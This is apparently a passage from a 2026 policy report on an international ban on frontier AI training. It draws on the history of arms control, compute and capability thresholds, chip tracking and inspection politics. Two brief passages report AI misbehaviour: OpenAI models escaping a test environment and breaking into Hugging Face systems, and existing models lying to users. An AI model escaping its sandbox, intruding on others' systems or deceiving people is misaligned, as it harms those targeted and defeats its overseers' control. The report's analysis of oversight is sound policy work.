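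In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following March a State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia was keeping to its voluntary halt on testing but would respond if the United States tested, the news agency Interfax reported. The same month, the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests.

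### Biological weapons: renunciation, then a ban without inspections

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological and chemical weapons, but many governments weakened the ban by reserving the right to use them in retaliation. Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The American programme had a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site in Utah.

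President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The usual explanation is that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. But secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore suggests that Nixon was deliberately sending a misleading message. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire germs as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, so the United States wanted to make such weapons look useless. The review also points to the heavy criticism the United States faced for spraying toxic herbicides during the Vietnam War.

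These explanations are compatible. A cheap, deadly weapon threatens the strongest country more than it helps, so that country gains if everyone gives the weapon up. Nixon's decision also made a treaty much easier to negotiate, because the United States no longer had a programme to protect. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

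The convention does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators hardly tried to include inspections, which would have been difficult because a laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much the same equipment. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, some twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the ban.

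Nixon's step therefore led quickly to a treaty, but the Soviet Union did not show the same restraint. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors did not believe the United States had stopped. With no inspectors in either country, those superiors had little reason to change their minds.

### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspections

A ban on chemical weapons took twenty years longer. Both superpowers had tens of thousands of tons and thought they might need them in a European war. This changed in the late 1980s. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran and killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, which showed that a ban on use alone could achieve little. In August 1987, while the missile treaty was nearing completion, the Soviet Union also accepted the principle of compulsory inspections for chemical weapons. As the Cold War ended, both governments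 were left with ageing, leaking stocks that they no longer expected to use.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit chemical weapons before they agreed to ban them. In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each. That agreement never entered into force, because the wider talks on a ban superseded it. The United States had also wanted to keep 2% of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined a ban. Bush dropped this demand in May 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993.

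The convention bans development, production, possession and use, and sends inspectors to military sites and private chemical plants. Its entry-into-force rule was much easier to meet than the test ban's, because any 65 ratifications were enough. Hungary provided the 65th in October 1996, so the treaty would take effect in April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. Countries outside it would have no say in running the new inspectorate, and their companies would face trade restrictions. The US Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. If the rule had required US ratification, the Senate would not have faced that deadline.

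The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes, in 2023. Inspections did not stop every violation. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, and Western governments hold Russia responsible for nerve agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020. The convention still has a much better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, although inspections may not be the main reason. By 1993 the United States and Russia, which held the largest chemical stocks, wanted to be rid of them, whereas in 1972 the Soviet Union was about to expand its biological weapons programme.

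### Did the partial agreements lead to the bans?

The table shows how long each partial limit came before a full ban on the same activity.

| Partial limit | What it left lawful | Full ban opened for signature | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Making and storing biological and chemical weapons | 1972 (biological), 1993 (chemical) | 47 and 68 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Underground tests | 1996 | 33 |
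| Ceiling on long-range missiles, 1972 | Existing launchers, extra warheads, bombers | None | – |
| Test limit, 1974 | Underground tests up to 150 kilotons | 1996 | 22 |
| Reykjavik formula, 1986 (never in force) | 100 warheads each | 1987 | 1 |
| Chemical weapons accord, 1990 (never in force) | 5,000 tons each | 1993 | 3 |

Where a limit took effect, a ban followed decades later or not at all. The two limits that never took effect, drafted in 1986 and 1990, were replaced by bans within three years, much as the Antarctic mining convention was. The rapid improvement in relations between the superpowers at the time could explain both why negotiators abandoned the limits and why they could agree on bans, so this pattern does not establish that putting a limit into force delays a ban.

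The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that a limit can relieve the pressure for a ban. The public mostly objected to fallout, and the treaty removed most of it. Governments then moved their tests underground, where few people noticed them. Most of the world's nuclear tests took place after the treaty. Had fallout continued, protests might have forced a full ban earlier. But talks on a full ban had already failed over inspections, and the US Senate might well have rejected one. The realistic alternative to the partial ban may have been more tests in the open air.

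Limits can also shift competition to weapons they don't cover. The 1972 ceiling counted launchers, so the two sides sought an advantage by adding warheads. Neither of the 1970s ceilings covered intermediate-range missiles, and a new arms race developed in those. Long-range weapons were capped for most of the next fifty years, but their numbers never approached zero. The last treaty that capped them expired in February 2026.

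Some limits did help, mainly by giving rivals practice in checking on each other. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit led to the joint measurements of 1988, and the missile inspections made it harder for either government to claim that chemical weapons inspections were unthinkable. President Bill Clinton signed the 1996 test ban with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the 33 years between the two signatures suggest the first treaty did not lead to the second on its own. Partial limits seem most likely to help a later ban when they build up inspection, and to delay one when they remove visible harm.

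### Two rivals that both prize AI

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up weapons they could do without. They had other missiles to cover the targets of the ones they destroyed, and nuclear weapons made biological and chemical weapons less necessary. They never agreed to give up the forces they considered essential. If the United States and China both expect frontier AI to determine their future economic and military strength, a training ban would be more like giving up those essential forces than like the bans the United States and the Soviet Union accepted.

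Fear could outweigh this. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would see the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, and argues that such fear made states accept intrusive nuclear inspections. Finke also cites an estimate, attributed to Kennedy, that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. But the treaty Kennedy signed the following year stopped only the tests that caused most of the fallout, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building warheads. Besides such fear, a ban on frontier training would probably require both governments to believe that winning the race would not make them safe, because the winner could lose control of its own AI.

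The unequal positions of the United States and China would be another obstacle. A halt would preserve the American lead for a time, as the test ban preserved the advantage of countries that had already tested, and China might refuse for the reasons India gave. But a government can accept an unequal deal if it badly wants the result. Under the missile treaty, Gorbachev gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan. China would find a halt easier to accept if the compute threshold left it some room to catch up, though this would also allow more of the training that the ban is meant to prevent.

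One government could also stop first and invite the other to follow. Nixon could renounce biological weapons in 1969 because the United States gave up little by doing so. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, but the United States continued its own, and the Soviet Union resumed after 18 months. A government that stopped all frontier training alone would give up far more than either of them did, and its rival might use the time to catch up. It could instead renounce training runs much larger than any company currently plans. This would do little to slow AI, but it might start talks. Those talks would need to go on to cover inspections, because the Soviet Union secretly kept a biological weapons programme after joining a ban that had none.

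A total ban would also be harder to verify for AI than it was for missiles. Finding a cluster of chips would not prove a violation the way finding an SS-20 missile would have, because the chips might only be running an existing model. The chemical industry is a closer comparison, because its plants make lawful products from ingredients that could also go into weapons, and its companies accepted inspections. But those companies did not depend on nerve gas for their income the way frontier AI companies depend on their models.

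An agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, could take effect sooner than one that needs many countries to ratify it. The missile treaty entered into force less than six months after it was signed because only two governments had to ratify it, while the test ban is still not in force after thirty years because all 44 countries on its list must ratify it. But a two-country agreement becomes harder to keep as others catch up, as happened to the missile treaty when China built the kinds of missiles the treaty banned. A training ban could begin with American and Chinese ratification alone, if it also gave other countries with advanced chips a strong reason to join before they could train frontier models themselves.

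## Defining what a ban on frontier AI training would forbid

Before the United States and China could ratify a ban on frontier training, they would have to agree on which training it forbids. Drafters have tried two kinds of limit. A compute limit bans training runs above a set number of operations, which a developer can calculate before starting. A capability limit bans AI that can do certain things, which is closer to what people fear, but nobody can reliably predict whether a training run will produce such an AI. As of December 2026, both kinds of ban exist only as proposals, and most of these proposals use one limit to make up for the weakness of the other.

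### Three compute limits in one draft

The most detailed compute ban is in the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

The draft limits further training of existing models because a ban would come too late to prevent their creation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had published the weights of many of these, so no government could stop people from using them, but governments could still stop people from improving them much. Pre-training gives a model its general abilities, and post-training then adapts it to particular kinds of work. The draft counts any new training of an older model as post-training and bans such runs above 10²³ FLOP. For a model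 originally trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this limit is a thousandth of the original compute.

Scher and colleagues set the main limit below the amount of training compute leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that the harm from setting the limit too high would be enormous. A low limit also leaves a margin for better training methods.

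They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had, whereas the draft would let AI developers keep their largest models. The draft would therefore favor companies that own such models over newcomers, who could never lawfully train an equal.

Under the draft, the head of its technical body could grant exceptions for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, but either the United States or China could veto the decision.

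The draft also bans superintelligence itself, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under a separate clause, unauthorised development that breaks the numerical limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer caught conducting an oversized training run could not defend itself by arguing that the model would have been harmless.

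### What sixteen chips can do

The draft's inspectors would not monitor clusters of 16 H100 chips or fewer, so the limits work only if such a cluster is too slow to break them. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. That is correct if the chips use 16-bit arithmetic and run at their full rated speed (100% utilisation) the whole time:

16 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

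10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The answer is the same at 50% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The run would take 18 days with 16-bit arithmetic at a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or about 40% utilisation.

| Limit in the draft | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s, 16-bit, 100% utilisation | Time at about 40% utilisation |
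|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model is banned | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is banned | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues expect the cap on cluster size to make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow", and two to five years is very slow for training a new model. The limit on improving existing models looks weaker, because someone with 16 chips could exceed it within six months, although 16 chips may not have enough memory to train the largest models.

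### An earlier compute cap

Miotti and Wasil (2023) had proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, states would regulate developers, for example by requiring risk assessments and outside audits.

Miotti's treaty bans developing, deploying, possessing and using systems above the ceiling. By mid-2025 it would have outlawed all of the 50 to 100 models above that ceiling, whereas the Scher draft leaves them in use.

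The two texts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now mostly train with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that few of its operations count. The Scher draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counts them as performed, whichever gives the higher total. Under that rule, switching to 8-bit numbers would save a developer time but would not allow a larger training run.

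Miotti's 2023 treaty also combines compute thresholds, which it calls "imperfect proxies," with a separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use.

### Two bills that ban superintelligence by name

In September 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain proposed national bans whose definitions start from AI capability. Both bills would also commit their governments to seek an international ban, so these definitions could end up in a treaty.

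Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill's definition covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, as well as AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

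The sponsors seem to have narrowed this definition in less than three weeks. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that would "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI at roughly the human level. Astra might therefore have fallen under the ban as first worded, but under the later wording OpenAI could argue that it matches people without exceeding them.

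The bill also sets a compute threshold for models that fall short of superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, while superintelligence would stay banned.

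People who broke or tried to evade either rule could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A day earlier, President Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that even the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares many of the sponsors' fears, preferred "a more measured approach". The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won both houses in the November elections.

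The British bill that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September defines superintelligence by its effect on the state. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could help someone build such a system.

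More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one is unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

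ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti runs, drafted the Sobel bill. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban on superintelligence would allow other AI development to continue for defence, science and the economy. The main political attraction of a capability line is that a legislator can oppose superintelligence without voting against any product people currently use.

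### Who could tell in advance?

Scher and colleagues would prefer a threshold based on capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer can state in its application how many chips it will use and for how long, but it cannot be as confident about whether the model will outperform people in most domains. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a threshold that includes models expected to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but concedes that such a rule may be hard to enforce.

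Testing a model during or after training is easier than predicting its abilities, but the tests are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues describe how small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm. The British government's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

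A high score on a test of biological knowledge can be ambiguous too. A model that fails probably cannot help an amateur make a weapon, but one that passes might not be able to either, because answering questions is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. The researcher Luca Righetti therefore suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would give much better evidence, but only after the developer had trained the model.

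No one could safely run that kind of trial for the catastrophic part of these definitions, so officials would have to infer whether an AI could destroy humanity from its lesser abilities. The British definition is also difficult to apply because it depends on the strength of the authorities as well as the ability of the AI. A lawful model might become unlawful, without changing, because someone found a flaw in government networks.

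OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in probably would not have met the British definition, since Hugging Face is not a public authority. A similar attack on a ministry might have met it, and OpenAI probably could not have known before training which of the two attacks its models would be capable of.

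One approach is to ban AI that shows warning signs. Casar said the American bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. These are easier to test for than the ability to overthrow a government. But Scher and colleagues point out that existing models already lie to their users, so a ban on AI that can deceive people, read literally, might cover most chatbots, which is much more than Casar appears to intend.

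Another answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Miotti and Wasil argue that companies should have to provide positive evidence of safety before they proceed, so doubt would count against a training run. This would make a capability line much stricter. But if nobody can predict what a large run will produce, no developer could supply that evidence. Officials would then need another way to decide which runs are small enough to be exempt from providing it, probably a compute threshold.

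A capability line is therefore most useful as a backstop. It can justify halting a run that shows alarming abilities halfway through, and it covers dangerous systems trained with little compute. But a company starting a training run cannot use it to determine whether the run is illegal, and a 20-year prison sentence would be hard to defend if the company could not know that at the start.

### A fixed number is not a fixed ban

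A compute limit is clear when it is set, but the capabilities it allows increase with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continues, a developer who stays within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will in two years be able to train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

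To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit at the same rate. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

limit = 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ

The limit would reach the draft's 10²² monitoring line when *r*ᵗ equals 100. The table shows how long that would take at rates of progress from half the historical factor to a very fast 60 times a year.

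| Fall in compute needed each year | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit reaches 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 13.5 months |

Once the limit falls to 10²² FLOP, the draft's middle category disappears, because any run large enough to need approval would be banned. The parties would then have to lower the monitoring threshold too and watch smaller clusters. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, the largest cluster they could safely ignore would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would be 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP after two years. A single H100 could reach that in about eight days at a realistic speed, so a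 treaty that relied on counting large clusters would no longer work.

The parties might not need to lower the limit so promptly if it started well below the level at which models become dangerous. If that level were 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a thousandfold margin. That margin would last 6.3 years if methods became three times as efficient each year, and about 20 months if they became 60 times as efficient each year. This is the strongest argument for starting low, but nobody knows where the danger begins, so nobody can say how much margin a given limit would leave.

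Average rates of progress can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would require the parties to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP almost at once, possibly with little warning. Progress might also speed up overall if AI takes over the work of AI researchers.

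### Why the draft also restricts research

The Scher draft relies on lower limits and is also designed to slow algorithmic progress. It would restrict research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification. Training runs that need approval could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

Based on the table, if research limits slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the ban would keep its strength for more than 11 years, instead of about four, before the limit met the monitoring line. Research limits are also the draft's only real protection against a different approach to AI that needs few chips, which might never come near a compute limit.

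Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the rules narrow and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments have restricted research before, including the publication of nuclear research.

However, ideas about training are much harder to contain than nuclear designs. Many are general mathematics or software that a researcher might develop for a harmless purpose, and one published paper can spread a method everywhere. The treaty would also have to define forbidden research in words, which would bring back the vagueness that a compute threshold was supposed to remove.

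### Objections to a compute line

Critics often complain that compute measures the effort of training a model, not the danger it poses. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers distrust compute as a measure because scaling laws are only observed trends. A large weather-prediction model could exceed a compute limit while a smaller, more capable and more dangerous model stayed under it.

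Training compute remains in use as a measure mostly because nobody has found a better one. Critics have suggested also using the model's design, data quality or number of parameters (the adjustable values that include its weights). Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, reply that design is hard to quantify and that no standard measure of data quality exists. The number of parameters is easy to state, but it tends to rise with training compute and is harder to monitor.

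The medical and self-driving exceptions in the Scher draft could reduce some of the harm to useful models, but they bring back human judgement. An official would have to decide whether a large medical model that can also write software is really a medical model. The draft's definition of AI has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad and should clearly exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

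A ban on new training also leaves existing models running, so it is enough by itself only while none of them is dangerous to use. It can therefore achieve less the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which would be much more invasive. It is harder to believe now than in 2025 that no model has reached that point, because OpenAI's president thinks one of the company's released models may be human-level.

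Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. The limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training of older models, but negotiators would have to decide whether to add together the compute from separate runs on the same model. If each run counted separately, a developer could evade the limit by splitting one large run into smaller ones.

Methods that leave the weights unchanged are harder to cover. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting (giving the model better instructions), and its compute limits do not count the operations a model performs while answering. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should include these operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models that improve by working longer on each problem could make their agreement less effective, but say it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted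 it soon. This is not very reassuring, because a treaty might take years to negotiate.

### Who could lower the limit

Because a compute limit is a number, the parties to a treaty can tighten it by a vote, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted their limits on CFCs. Making a capability definition stricter means changing its wording, which would normally require a treaty amendment and new ratifications.

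Existing draft agreements on compute give the power to change limits to very different bodies. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each would have a veto.

A companion version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same compute limits but a council of 15, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. That would take eight votes if everyone votes, or six if only the minimum of ten members attend and all of them vote. A lower limit could therefore pass even if the United States and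 China both voted against it.

Miotti's treaty has parties review the thresholds at least once a year, but it gives the power to adjust them to an international agency that the parties only promise to negotiate about. Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revision every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would halve about every nine weeks, and a yearly review would be far too slow.

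The American and Chinese vetoes would make the Scher draft easier for those two governments to sign. But either country could then weaken the ban over time by refusing to lower the compute limit. The limit would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP while better methods let developers do more with that much compute.

Negotiators could reverse this by writing a falling limit into the treaty from the start, as the Montreal Protocol did with its first cuts in CFCs. An AI treaty could divide its compute limit by three every year unless the parties agreed otherwise, and allow a faster cut after a discovery like the transformer. Each country could keep its veto, but a government that wanted to train more capable models would need the others' consent.

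## Monitoring a ban and keeping the option open

A compute limit restrains a government only if its rivals would find out when it trained a model above the limit. No international body checks for this today. The Scher draft has the most detailed plan for doing so. Inspectors would follow AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre and then check what the chips compute. Governments could take the early steps with methods they already use, but the later steps still need research, and some would reveal information useful to a military rival.

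### Finding and gathering the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in AI hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print these chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that goes with them. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories in the world produce all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would also need access to.

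Under the Scher draft, inspectors would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could sell each other chips fairly freely, but selling chip-making machines would need American and Chinese approval, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

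Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more, which have a visible footprint and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. The table shows their schedule for registering clusters, the power the chips draw, and the time the chips would need to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.

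| H100s in the cluster | Power drawn by the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 5 years | Year 2 |

This schedule leaves a gap because someone with just under 100 chips could finish a banned training run in about ten months, more than a year before the deadline for finding those chips. The treaty text is stricter and allows only 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips, but that looks unrealistic because the expected search time in its own appendix is two years.

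Governments would find small clusters mostly through police work. They could require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with sales records, buy chips back and question the technicians who build data centres. Foreign governments cannot do this themselves, so they have to judge whether the search was honest. Smuggled chips make that harder because they may be missing from the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

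Once governments have found the chips, the draft requires them to house every cluster above the 16-chip threshold in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each party would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors confirmed that it had been destroyed.

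The technology for watching declared equipment already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI sites would be easier to monitor if they housed only AI computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that readings of a site's total power use help little if other power-hungry computers share the building.

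### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Inspectors can count chips but cannot yet reliably tell what the chips are computing. One idea is to slow the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips, which would make a large training run very inefficient but barely affect inference. In a large training run, the groups process different data and must constantly exchange the resulting changes to the model's weights. Groups that are only answering users' questions have little to exchange. Researchers continue to publish progress on training models with less communication, which makes this approach less effective.

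Another idea is to have the owner declare what each chip did, after which a small part of the work is repeated elsewhere. If the results match, the rest of the declaration is probably true. In 2025, Scher described both methods as early-stage research.

In the long run, monitoring might be built into the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes building a cap on operations into the hardware, but acknowledges that some such mechanisms are not ready to use. They are difficult to secure because a chip's owner may be a government with years to tamper with it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand such tampering would take two to five years to develop, and saw little progress in the year that followed. In 2026, Barnett still thought the technology had to advance beyond prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)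 proposes six layers of verification, some built into chips, some in separate devices and some relying on people, presumably so that a single failure would not defeat the whole system.

If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off. This fallback needs no new technology, since an inspector can easily confirm that a chip has no power. But it would turn a ban on training into a ban on all AI use, at least at that site. Better monitoring would therefore make a ban much less burdensome for the companies and countries that accept it.

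### What a rival learns by looking

Inspections can fail for political reasons even when the technology works. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states reject arms control, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. But the rival may also see things that would help it in a war.

They model a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. If *d* is the chance that monitoring detects secret arming, a deal that depends on inspections is possible only when

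*L* ≤ *d* ≤ *H*

Here *L* is the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating, and *H* is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. Above *H*, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned from inspections than by keeping the deal. If *L* is greater than *H*, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

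After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that both protected him and hid weapons work, so admitting them could put him at risk. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

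The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not need inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had.

Satellites can see a large data centre, but the same chips inside might serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency or a weapons programme. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) lists what inspectors could learn while checking a training run, including how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its work. AI increases the risk of exposing secrets, because better analysis can extract more of them from the same records, including records that a rival stored years earlier.

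The missile talks of the 1980s suggest how to verify compliance without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that kind of access to its own factories. Negotiators settled on narrower access, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one. An AI equivalent would confirm that nobody had broken the compute limit and reveal nothing else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that even a sealed military data centre could release such short statements, but says they would prove nothing about sites without the necessary devices. Daley reports recent success in reducing leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that such methods would hold up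 against a government.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) sets three tests for a monitoring technology: its effect on concealment, its effect on what states can observe without help, and control over information. The Scher draft does poorly on control because its technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. This would reassure each government about the other but also give each the most information to exploit. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would be safer, if both governments trusted it.

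The draft tries to protect secrets by allowing lighter checks at sensitive sites, but a rival would most suspect a hidden project at those sites. It also lets parties request a challenge inspection of any suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The executive council must approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but as Iraq showed, a government may refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating.

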